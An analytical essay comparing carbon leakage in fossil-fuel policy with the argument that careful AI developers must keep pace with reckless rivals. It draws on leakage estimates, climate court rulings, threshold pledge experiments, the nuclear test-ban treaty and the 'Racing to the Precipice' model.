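# Why it matters who develops advanced AI first, although it does not matter who emits carbon

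## Why it does not matter who emits a ton of carbon

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a Norwegian ferry or an Indian steelworks. Climate agreements depend on this, because it lets negotiators add up the cuts that countries promise and compare the total with a target. Who develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does matter, because companies and states differ in how carefully they test and contain their systems and in what they would do with a very powerful one. The same amount of restraint can therefore lower or raise the danger, depending on who holds back. Some developers who regard themselves as careful conclude that they ought to stay near the front and keep building. Oil and coal producers have made an argument of the same form for years, and economists can quantify it in their case.

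### Interchangeable tons

Economists call a good fungible when one unit has the same effect as any other, whoever supplies it. Carbon dioxide is very nearly fungible. Winds spread it from one hemisphere to the other within a year or two, so the air over Antarctica holds nearly the same concentration as the air over Europe. A substantial part of today's emissions will still be in the air centuries from now, and the temperature depends on the running total. The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019), summarising a climate scientist's evidence in a case about a coal mine, wrote that "it matters not which fossil fuel reserves are burned or not burned", so long as most of them stay in the ground.

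The harm from some other pollutants depends on where they are emitted. Soot stays in the air for days or weeks and comes down fairly near its source. It damages the lungs of people downwind, and it warms more where it settles on snow and darkens it, so a ton emitted near the Arctic or upwind of a city does more harm than a ton emitted over the open ocean. Methane spreads everywhere, as carbon dioxide does, but it traps far more heat per ton and mostly breaks down within a couple of decades. To express methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, one has to choose a period over which to compare their warming, usually 20 or 100 years. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this choice affects which oil fields one should close first.

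Emissions are interchangeable only in their effect on the climate, which leaves questions of blame and fairness open. The Paris Agreement calls on developed countries to take the lead in cutting emissions, although a ton they avoid helps the climate no more than a ton avoided elsewhere.

Because the tons are interchangeable, a country's emissions can be added up into a single number. The Norwegian government's *Information necessary to track progress made in implementing and achieving NDCs* puts Norway's emissions for 2023 at 46.7 million tons, excluding land use and forests. Scientists can turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount the world may still emit, and compare it with the known coal, oil and gas reserves. Diplomats can measure how far countries' pledges fall short. After the Cancún climate conference of 2010, the United Nations Environment Programme added up the pledges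 and found that they would leave emissions 14 to 17 billion tons above the needed level by 2030. A Dutch court relied on that figure in 2015 when it rejected the government's argument that the Netherlands emits too little to matter.

A firm that finds it expensive to cut emissions can pay another firm to cut instead, with the same effect on the climate. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes an odd consequence of this. Suppose a group of countries fixes a cap on its joint emissions and issues permits up to the cap, as the European Union's trading system did before 2018. If one member then closes a power station to save a ton, it frees a permit that someone else uses, and total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. The effect is 100% under a fixed cap, zero under a plain carbon tax, and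 somewhere in between under most of the hybrid systems now in use.

### Leakage

The waterbed is an extreme case of leakage. Leakage is the extra harm that occurs elsewhere because one party holds back, divided by the harm that party avoided. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tons and others emit 20 more as a result, leakage is 20% and global emissions fall by 80 tons. At 100% leakage, the country's cut leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 100% it increases them.

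When a country taxes or caps the fossil fuel it burns, emissions rise elsewhere in two main ways. Its steelmakers, for example, lose orders to foreign steelmakers who pay no carbon price. The country also buys less fuel, which lowers the world price, so people elsewhere buy more. In most models, the lower fuel price accounts for the larger part of the increase.

Estimates of carbon leakage usually fall between 5% and 25%. For manufacturing, the OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* reports a median of about 3% and an average of 14%; small open economies and heavy industries such as basic metals raise the average. The research review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* finds lower rates where a scheme covers more of the world's emissions, as one would expect, since production has fewer places left to go.

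In a few models, climate policy in rich countries backfires and raises global emissions. The best known is in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker 2005), where leakage reaches 130%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives Babiker's full range as 25% to 130% and traces the high end to the assumptions that energy-intensive goods are identical wherever firms make them, that production gets cheaper as it grows, and that firms behave strategically. Under these assumptions, a modest cost at home can move much of an industry abroad. The IPCC adds that real market conditions make this unlikely.

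Leakage is higher when a country restricts extraction. The price effect is then reversed, since less oil on the market raises the price and leads producers elsewhere to pump more. Prest and colleagues derive the leakage rate from supply and demand. Let S be the number of extra barrels that producers supply when the price rises by a dollar, and D the number of barrels that consumers give up. Removing one barrel from the market raises the price by 1/(S + D) dollars, which is enough for the two responses together to fill the gap. Producers therefore replace S/(S + D) of the barrel, and that fraction is the leakage. It is 50% if producers and consumers respond equally. It reaches 100% only if consumers buy the same amount of oil at any price (D is zero) or producers would supply unlimited extra oil at the going price. Supporters of drilling in the United States have often assumed 100% leakage,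 which they call "perfect substitution".

The best recent estimates come from Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*. They estimated how oil companies responded to 84 tax reforms between 2000 and 2019, then used the results to simulate an extra 20-point tax on oil production. If only the OECD countries levy it, leakage is 16–37% in the first five years and rises to 58–82% by the end of the century, because the higher oil price leads companies to explore in countries without the tax. Averaged over the whole period, the rest of the world cancels 47–73% of the OECD's cut. Because this is well short of 100%, the OECD countries acting alone still cut emissions by 54 to 107 billion tons by 2100, compared with 85 to 161 billion if all producers join.

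### Norway's clean oil

The substitution argument holds that one's own restraint achieves little or does harm because someone else, perhaps worse, steps in. Norway is a good test because the premise that dirtier producers would take its place is largely true. *Greenhouse gas emissions and other emissions to the air* (2024), from the oil industry association Offshore Norge, shows that Norwegian fields emit little per unit produced compared with other regions. For gas sold to Europe, Offshore Norge (2021) stated that Russian pipeline gas had four times the emission intensity of Norwegian gas, and liquefied gas from the United States almost nine times, excluding emissions from burning the gas.

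Producing oil in Norway emits far less greenhouse gas than burning it. According to Offshore Norge's *Climate and environmental report 2024* (2024), Norway produced oil and gas equal to about 233 million cubic metres of oil in 2023 and emitted 11.1 million tons of greenhouse gases in doing so. At 6.29 barrels to the cubic metre, that is about 8 kilograms a barrel. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 430 kilograms, the value that Ahlvik and colleagues use, so extraction accounts for roughly 2% of the total. The Local reports that Robbie Andrew of the climate research centre Cicero expected the oil and gas that Norway produced in 2023 to cause 475 million tons of emissions worldwide, 40 times what the country emits in producing it.

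Norway has put a good deal of effort into cutting the emissions it counts as its own, which are smaller than those from the fuel it exports. The government uses a significant share of the country's renewable power to electrify oil and gas production. The Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Norway's GHG emissions and climate policies* points out that this can lower the first kind of emissions while increasing the second.

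Norwegian restraint would backfire only if leakage times the emissions of the replacement barrel exceeded the 438 or so kilograms that the Norwegian barrel causes. Prest and colleagues put Canadian oil sands, some of the dirtiest oil on the market, at about 650 kilograms a barrel from well to exhaust. Closing some oil sands production saves about 280 of those kilograms if other oil sands fill the gap, which implies leakage of about 57%. At that rate, a replacement for Norwegian oil would have to cause some 770 kilograms, more than oil sands do. Even if every replacement barrel came from oil sands, leakage would have to exceed two-thirds. Including refining and transport, which the 438 kilograms omit, would raise these thresholds further. Prest and colleagues also varied all the uncertain quantities at once in 1.53 million simulated cases from around the world, and nearly 99% showed a net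 reduction. The typical saving was 40–50% of the barrel's gross emissions.

Norwegian estimates are less favourable to restraint. *Increased Norwegian oil production increases global emissions* (2023), a Vista Analyse report paid for by four environmental groups opposed to drilling, estimates that each extra Norwegian barrel adds a net 47 kilograms of emissions, or 90 in a future with strong climate policy. The 47 kilograms is about a tenth of the gross figure, so even by this estimate, substitution cancels most of the benefit of leaving the oil in the ground. The industry's case looks a good deal stronger for gas, which competes with coal and adds only about 6 kilograms net for the same amount of energy.

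The consultancy Rystad Energy reached different conclusions in reports for the industry association and for the petroleum ministry. Vista Analyse attributes the disagreement to assumptions about how markets respond, what replaces what, and how polluting the replacement is. Oil Change International's *Effective, equitable, and 1.5°C-aligned Norwegian oil and gas policy* (2023) also criticizes the second Rystad report's assumptions. These disputes are all over inputs, and better data could narrow them.

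Even a small net cut in emissions may be worthwhile if it is cheap. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, looked for the cheapest mix of cuts in the fuel Norway burns and the oil it extracts, and concluded that most of the reductions should come from extracting less. Holtsmark (2018), in *Supply side climate policy in Norway*, reads the wider literature the same way. Tina Bru disagreed as petroleum minister, citing "very small reductions in emissions at a high cost" (quoted by Science Norway). This is a weaker claim than the one about dirtier oil, because she grants that extracting less helps a little and objects to the cost.

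### The Rocky Hill coal mine

A judge considered the substitution argument in the Australian case *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal, which steelmakers use, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. A planning commission refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed. Mining the coal would have emitted about 1.8 million tons of greenhouse gases, and burning it at least 36 million.

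The company's expert, Dr Fisher, claimed that demand for steel was growing and that steelmakers had few substitutes for coking coal. If Australia did not supply the coal, Fisher argued, investors would open mines in India or Indonesia and the emissions would happen anyway. Fisher also claimed that emissions might increase, because Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

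Brian Preston, chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, accepted neither claim. Whether a foreign mine would replace the lost coal depends on demand, other sources of supply and prices, and the company had offered no evidence of how these would develop. Preston cited a 2017 ruling in which an American appeal court rejected a federal agency's assumption of perfect substitution because it was unsupported and contradicted basic supply and demand. It was also not inevitable that India or Indonesia would approve a new mine, since they had their own climate commitments and might follow Australia's example.

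The company's own market expert agreed with the local opponents' expert that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, so there was little reason to expect mining to move abroad. This defeats the company's claim about dirtier coal and standards abroad, but it is in tension with the rest of the judgment's reasoning. If other Australian mines supply the steelmakers, some substitution does take place, and a good part of the 36 million tons is emitted anyway, though the judgment does not estimate how much.

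Preston also argued, without relying on any estimate, that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other project might cause the same one. This is a reasonable rule for a planning authority, which must decide on the application in front of it, but it is less convincing as a guide to what will happen to the climate, since somebody who cares only about total emissions does need to know what the other mines will do. The outcome of the appeal did not depend on this argument, because Preston held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it and that its emissions were an additional reason.

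The judgment has still been influential. A state commission used similar reasoning to reject another large coal mine, Bylong, later in 2019 (Environmental Law Australia, *Gloucester Resources case*). In October 2026 Australia's highest court struck down the approval of a mine expansion because the authorities had not properly examined the emissions from coal burned overseas (Drugmand, 2026, *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*). On 13 November the Supreme Court of Norway held unanimously that the government must assess the emissions from burning a field's oil and gas before it approves the field (*Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig*, 2026). It also held, by six votes to five, that the assessment must include the combined emissions of the other existing and approved Norwegian projects. The three developments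 in question may continue while the ministry reassesses them (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). These rulings settle which emissions governments must count. They leave open what share of those emissions rival producers would cause anyway, which economists can estimate.

### What is different about AI

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The front-runner's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the front-runner has now. According to the keep-pace argument, which applies the substitution argument to these developers, a careful developer should stay at the frontier because stopping would leave the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has built a version of this argument into its safety policy.

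The arithmetic does not support the oil producers' argument, largely because burning a barrel releases about the same carbon wherever the barrel comes from. Replacement oil can be somewhat dirtier but not ten times dirtier, so leakage has to be very high before restraint does harm. No such limit applies to AI developers, who differ in how thoroughly they test a system, how well they contain it, and whether they would delay a release over a bad result. If the developer that steps in is several times more likely to cause a disaster, even modest leakage makes stopping a mistake. If the differences are slight, the argument for keeping pace is about as weak as the Norwegian argument for oil.

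Differences in values make developers even harder to compare. One of two equally careful developers might intend to sell a product widely, and the other to strengthen a government's control over its people. Oil ministers can agree on what a ton of carbon is even when they disagree about everything else, but there is no such unit for how bad it would be if a particular company or state had the most powerful AI. The people making that judgment also often want to be first themselves.

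Being first to develop advanced AI may also bring a lasting advantage. A rival that sells Norway's lost barrels this year earns some money, and next year the oil market looks much the same. But AI systems help to build their successors, so a developer that gets ahead may be able to stay ahead and set terms for everyone else. The order in which developers arrive would then matter, and a sum of pledges does not show that order. This is a problem for any AI agreement modelled on climate agreements or on laboratory games in which players pay into a common pot to reach a target.

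Leakage could also be low, or even negative, if rivals slow down when a leading developer does, much as Preston thought India might follow Australia. Ahlvik and colleagues could use 84 tax reforms to infer how oil companies behave, but there is no comparable record of how rivals respond when frontier developers stop.

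## Threshold pledge games when units of restraint are not equal

Researchers have tested promises of restraint in the laboratory, mostly with climate negotiations in mind. In a threshold public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, and all risk a loss if the total falls short of a target. The game models a pledge-and-threshold agreement, in which parties promise amounts of restraint and judge success by whether the sum reaches a target. Players often miss targets that all of them would profit from reaching. These experiments leave out a difficulty that arises with AI, where the effect of restraint depends on who exercises it, because each euro in the game does the same good whoever pays it.

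### A €120 target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, and the group needed €120 by the end. If the group reached that target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the money in the account was used to buy a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group.

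If every player pays an equal share of the target, which is €20 or €2 a round, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has €40 but may lose it, and keeps on average €4 when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only in the 90% version.

Ten groups played each version. With a 90% chance of loss, five groups reached €120 and the other five narrowly missed it. With a 50% chance, one group succeeded, and with a 10% chance, none did.

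The five failures in the 90% version are the most worrying result, since nobody gained from them. But players have a reason to underpay. A player who pays €18 instead of €20 is €2 better off if somebody else covers the gap, and nearly €18 worse off on average if nobody does. If several players in a group take that small gamble, the pot can end up a few euros short.

The players in this game were identical. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and then gave the six players different starting sums, from €20 to €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones. This is unfair, but a euro from the poorest player still counts as much toward the target as a euro from the richest.

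### Pledges and a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, added a round of negotiation. Each group had ten players, who could each contribute up to 20 chips. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

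80% of the groups reached the threshold when the players knew it was 150, but the average chance of success was 7% when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have a comparable effect on success.

Uncertainty about the threshold can remove a player's incentive to contribute. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip in the pot returns €0.05 to each player. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group has 149. The last chip costs its buyer €1 and prevents a €15 loss for that player, so buying it is an easy decision. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the return from the pot, but the chip still costs €1. No individual gains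 by paying for it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

In their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty a group should be able to tolerate. Their theory predicts that groups will succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it, and the players behaved much as predicted. On average, they contributed only about half of what they had pledged.

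Students in Vienna who played a very similar game did much better. Six in ten groups reached a known threshold of 150, and the average chance of success was still 50% when players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. These students mostly kept their pledges, so the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg observed may have been due as much to distrust among the players as to the hidden threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players also cooperate more when there is a threshold at an unknown location than when there is no threshold.

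Negotiators over AI would be playing the version of the game with a hidden threshold, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes too dangerous to control. Climate negotiators have the same problem with tipping points. Better science could narrow the range of possible thresholds in both cases, but it would not settle who contributes.

### The reckless sixth player

Suppose that five careful players in the €120 game give €24 each and a reckless sixth gives nothing. The group still meets its target. The five have reason to resent the sixth, who keeps €40 while they keep €16 each, but the simulated climate is as safe as if everyone had paid €20.

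Suppose the money stands for restraint in developing AI, so paying in means slowing down or spending effort on safety. The sixth player, who has paid nothing, is also the likely first developer of a very powerful system. The pot still holds €120, but the danger is nearly what it was before anyone paid. It may even be greater, because the five who slowed down have made it more likely that the sixth develops such a system first.

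A simple formula shows what the sum of the pledges misses:

**risk = sum over developers of (chance of being first × chance of catastrophe if first)**

The argument assumes that one developer develops advanced AI first and that this developer's care determines the outcome. The developers' chances of being first add up to 100%, so if one developer's chance falls, the combined chance of the others rises by the same amount.

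These numbers are illustrative. Careful developer C has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and reckless developer R has a 25% chance. If both race, C has a 60% chance of being first. If one pauses alone, it will probably lose the race. If both pause, their chances of being first stay the same, and each uses the time to cut its risk of causing a catastrophe by 40%.

| Who pauses | Chance that C is first | Chance that R is first | Catastrophe if C is first | Catastrophe if R is first | Total risk |
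|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 40% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| C alone | 10% | 90% | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| R alone | 95% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| Both | 60% | 40% | 3% | 15% | 7.8% |

When both race, C contributes 3 percentage points to the total risk (60% of 5%) and R contributes 10 (40% of 25%). If C pauses alone, its contribution falls by 2.5 points to 0.5, while R's rises by 12.5 points to 22.5. The leakage is 12.5 divided by 2.5, or 500%, compared with 5% to 25% in most estimates for carbon.

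If R pauses alone, it avoids 8.75 points of danger and C adds 1.75, a leakage of 20%. An agreement that counted pauses would give C and R the same credit, although C's pause adds 10 points to the danger and R's removes a net 7.

The leakage is 500% because R takes over all of the chance that C gives up, and R is five times as dangerous. If R took over only a fraction of that chance, perhaps because C's pause made it less likely that anyone would build the system at all, the leakage would be five times that fraction. C's restraint would backfire whenever R took over more than a fifth of the chance C gave up. For Norwegian oil, the corresponding threshold was about two-thirds, even with oil sands as the replacement.

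A joint pause helps in this example only because the developers use the time to reduce their risks. If they sat idle and then resumed the race, the total risk would still be 13%. The joint pause also does slightly worse than a pause by R alone, and would do better only if both developers cut their risks by more than 54%. On these numbers, the best feasible outcome for everyone is that R stops and C carries on. R is unlikely to agree, and may well believe that it is the careful developer.

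### When racing is itself dangerous

The example so far favors the keep-pace argument, because it holds the 5% and the 25% fixed whether or not C races. In practice, both C and R have less time to test a system, and more reason to release it after a doubtful result, when a competitor is close behind.

Suppose that C's decision to race adds ten percentage points to both developers' risks. C now has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and R has a 35% chance. If C is first 60% of the time, the overall risk is 9 plus 14 points, or 23%. The risk is the same when C pauses alone, so racing no longer lowers it. If racing added 11 points, C would do better to pause.

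By racing, C moves some of the chance of being first from R to itself. The benefit is the amount of chance moved multiplied by the difference between the two developers' risks. In the example, C moves 50 percentage points of chance and the risks differ by 20 points, so racing reduces risk by 10 points, minus whatever the race adds to everybody's risk.

The benefit of keeping pace shrinks quickly if C is less careful than it thinks. Suppose C's own risk is 20% instead of 5%, while R's is still 25%. The total risk is then 22% if both race and 24.5% if C pauses alone. Leakage is still above 100%, at 125%, but keeping pace lowers the total risk by only 2.5 points. If the race adds three points to both risks, C should stop.

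A joint pause also looks better when C's figure is 20%, because it lowers the total to 13.2%, while a pause by R alone leaves it above 20%. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rival therefore has more to gain from a deal than from winning.

Much therefore depends on how each developer estimates its own risk and its rival's. Suppose two companies each have a true risk of 15%, but each believes that its own risk is 5% and its rival's is 25%. Both conclude that they must keep pace. Because they are equally dangerous, the risk is the same whichever company wins. If the race adds ten percentage points, the world faces a 25% risk instead of the 15% it could have faced, while both companies think they are making things safer.

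C's pause could also lead R to test more thoroughly, since R would have no competitor nearby. In the original example, R's risk would have to fall from 25% to about 14% for C's pause to do no harm. That is a large improvement to expect from a careless developer, though it could happen if R is careless mostly because it is rushing.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The climate games add up contributions, but many public goods work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared summing with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the level of protection that the smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, the level that the largest contributor provides.

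Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined work, the wall is a total-effort good. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one energetic builder can protect everyone.

Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies the same distinction to problems between countries. Limiting climate change takes the combined efforts of all countries. Polio is a weakest-link problem, since the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everybody, and Barrett calls such goods "single best efforts". He gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states must agree on what not to do.

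People's incentives depend on how their efforts combine. In Varian's model of total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost of effort does all the work and the others free-ride. When the weakest link determines the outcome, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant, so people tend to match each other, at a high level or a low one. Hirshleifer found that too little effort is less of a problem in weakest-link cases than when efforts are added together, and more of a problem when only the best effort counts.

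Varian shows that if some people find effort more burdensome than others do, adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable, because someone who finds effort easy is likely to be among them. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may put in less effort than anyone else. If AI safety has a weakest link, each additional frontier developer raises the risk of failure, even if the average developer is conscientious.

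In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain that companies and countries are likely to invest too little in AI safety because each bears the burden of its own measures while everyone shares the benefit. They also point out that a few leading developers and states have most of the power to make development safe. This makes the problem different from one in which every contribution counts equally.

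AI safety has several parts, so no single one of the three rules fits all of it. Safety research is closest to a best-shot good, because if one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception by an AI system, every other laboratory can use it. But some safety work also makes systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, and its owners may have good reason to keep it private.

Restraint among frontier AI developers is closer to a weakest-link game, in which the outcome depends on whoever restrains least. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the firm that is behind stops completely, the danger does not fall. If the leader stops, the danger falls as safety research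 catches up, but only until the other firm overtakes the leader.

In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. If making the leader's system safe would take two years of safety research, the leader has to wait two years before the risk is zero. The model treats the two firms as equally dangerous at the same capability, so it can't represent a careful C and a reckless R. Even so, the two firms' restraint can't be added together like money pledged to a common fund.

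In its most ambitious form, the keep-pace argument treats AI as a best-shot good. A careful developer gets there first and uses its system to protect everyone against careless developers, whose mistakes then no longer matter much. The risk formula assumes this protection works, because it counts only the risk from the first developer. Suppose instead that the second developer's system is as dangerous as it would have been had it come first. The world then has to survive both C and R. The chance of that is 95% times 75%, or about 71%, so the risk is roughly 29% whoever comes first.

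C's lead is then valuable only if C can use it, for example to give R better safety methods or persuade governments to stop R. Stopping every later developer by force would take a great deal of power, and other countries would have good reason to fear the company or state that had it. The best-shot view therefore requires a leading developer that is careful, willing and able to protect the rest, and trusted by others with that ability. Judging by the models, it is safer to assume that restraint at the frontier depends on the weakest link, although a developer who is far behind matters less than one who may soon lead.

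Groups can succeed in weakest-link games. The Vienna students also played a version in which each of the ten players had to reach the threshold individually. When they knew the threshold was 15 chips each, nine groups out of ten succeeded, more than when only the group's total counted. When the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average chance of success dropped to 15%. Only about one player in twenty contributed nothing, but the others could not make up for that player.

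Varian reaches a similar conclusion from the law of liability. In the weakest-link case, he suggests setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls below it pay for the damage if the system fails. This gives everyone a reason to meet the standard, and it gives them one level of effort to aim for out of the many possible. A clear minimum that every frontier developer must meet should therefore work better than a total to which each contributes as it likes. But compensation is of little use after a global catastrophe, so for AI the penalty would have to come before an accident happens.

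### Weighted pledges

One way to repair a pledge-and-threshold agreement is to give some parties' restraint more weight. Climate negotiators weight gases when they express methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. They also weighted countries in the Paris Agreement, which took effect once at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. A large emitter therefore counted for more toward the emissions threshold than a small one.

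For AI, the natural weight is the amount by which a party's restraint lowers the total risk. In the example, R's pause lowers the risk by 7 percentage points if C is racing, and by about 15 points, from 23% to 7.8%, if C has already paused. C's pause has a negative weight because it raises the risk in both cases, though by much less if R has also paused. Each party's weight therefore depends on what the others have promised, so a treaty could not set the weights as fixed numbers.

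The weights would also be hard to agree on. Chemists can measure how much heat methane traps, but no instrument can measure whether one company is five times as likely as another to cause a catastrophe. Few companies or governments would sign a document that described them this way. If a higher weight also brought payments or other concessions, developers would have a reason to look dangerous.

Negotiators could instead use something they can measure, such as the computing power a developer owns or how capable its best system is. That would give most weight to the developers who are likely to be first, which is half of the formula, but it would leave out how careful they are. In the example, C would count for more than R because C is slightly ahead, so an agreement could get most of its points from C's pause, the one that makes matters worse.

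### Naming the parties that must join

The other fix is to name the parties that must join before the agreement takes effect. The best-known example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In the text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), every member makes the same central promise not to carry out any nuclear explosions and to prevent them anywhere under its control.

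The negotiators knew that this promise would mean much more from some countries than from others. They listed 44 states in an annex to the treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these were the states with nuclear power plants or research reactors that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it (given their final legal consent). Ratifications by other countries cannot make up for a missing one.

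This rules out the case of the reckless sixth player, since an agreement that names that player cannot take effect without them. It also gives every named state a veto. Even after forty-three ratifications, a single government can keep the treaty from binding anybody, whether because it wants to test, hopes for a concession, or cannot get the treaty through its own parliament. Hirshleifer wrote that for weakest-link goods each individual "has a veto on the total", and the annex creates the same situation by law.

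Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. According to a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 states on the list. Nine ratifications from that list were still missing in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty without ratifying it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

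Russia, the ninth holdout, ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A veto can spread this way because each holdout gives the others an excuse not to ratify.

Ratifications by countries outside the list of 44 do not bring the test ban closer to taking effect, even though it is one of the more successful treaties in the world by number of members. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, reports that delegates at a conference in September 2025 welcomed a new ratification by Papua New Guinea, which is not on the list.

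Even if the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty were in force, it would not bind a determined state for long, because members may withdraw with six months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). But the treaty seems to have some influence without being in force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, warned at the end of August 2026 that any resumption of testing would erode restraint and could lead other states to test in return, which implies that some restraint remained.

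A veto is easier to justify for AI than for nuclear tests. If 35 states stop testing and nine do not, the world is probably still somewhat better off than if nobody stops. In the illustrative example, an agreement that binds only C raises the risk from 13% to 23%, so C would be right to insist that nothing takes effect until R has joined. But R can then refuse, or ask for a great deal in return, and meanwhile the risk stays at 13% when it could be 7.8%.

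The list for AI could be much shorter than 44, with fewer vetoes, since only a few companies and states work at the frontier. But it would go out of date sooner. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, so the 1996 list was a reasonable guide to who might test a bomb in the following decade. AI companies have reached the frontier within a few years of being founded. An agreement could instead require every developer who reaches a set level of computing power or capability to join. The autumn 2026 proposals to limit AI capability would need a rule like this. It would bring in newcomers automatically, but each would also get a veto unless the agreement stayed in force while governments pressed the newcomer to sign.

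## The "Racing to the precipice" model and its successors

The case for keeping pace depends on how much danger the race adds. The two-developer example used an assumed figure for this. Game theorists have tried to derive it from what the competitors want and what they know about each other. The best-known attempt is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, teams that are all equally careful by nature can still come close to certain disaster.

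### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

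A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Because the scale runs down to disaster, even bitter enemies can have a low enmity in this sense. In 1942, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the oceans or the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity. His view amounts to an enmity of nearly zero, though he later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three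 in a million.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes when

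**s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e**

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. (Lower levels can also be stable if e is below 1, but only if the second team stands ready to win at a level of safety so poor that it would rather lose.)

If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe and there is no disaster. The teams' skills and habits are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how much they mind losing.

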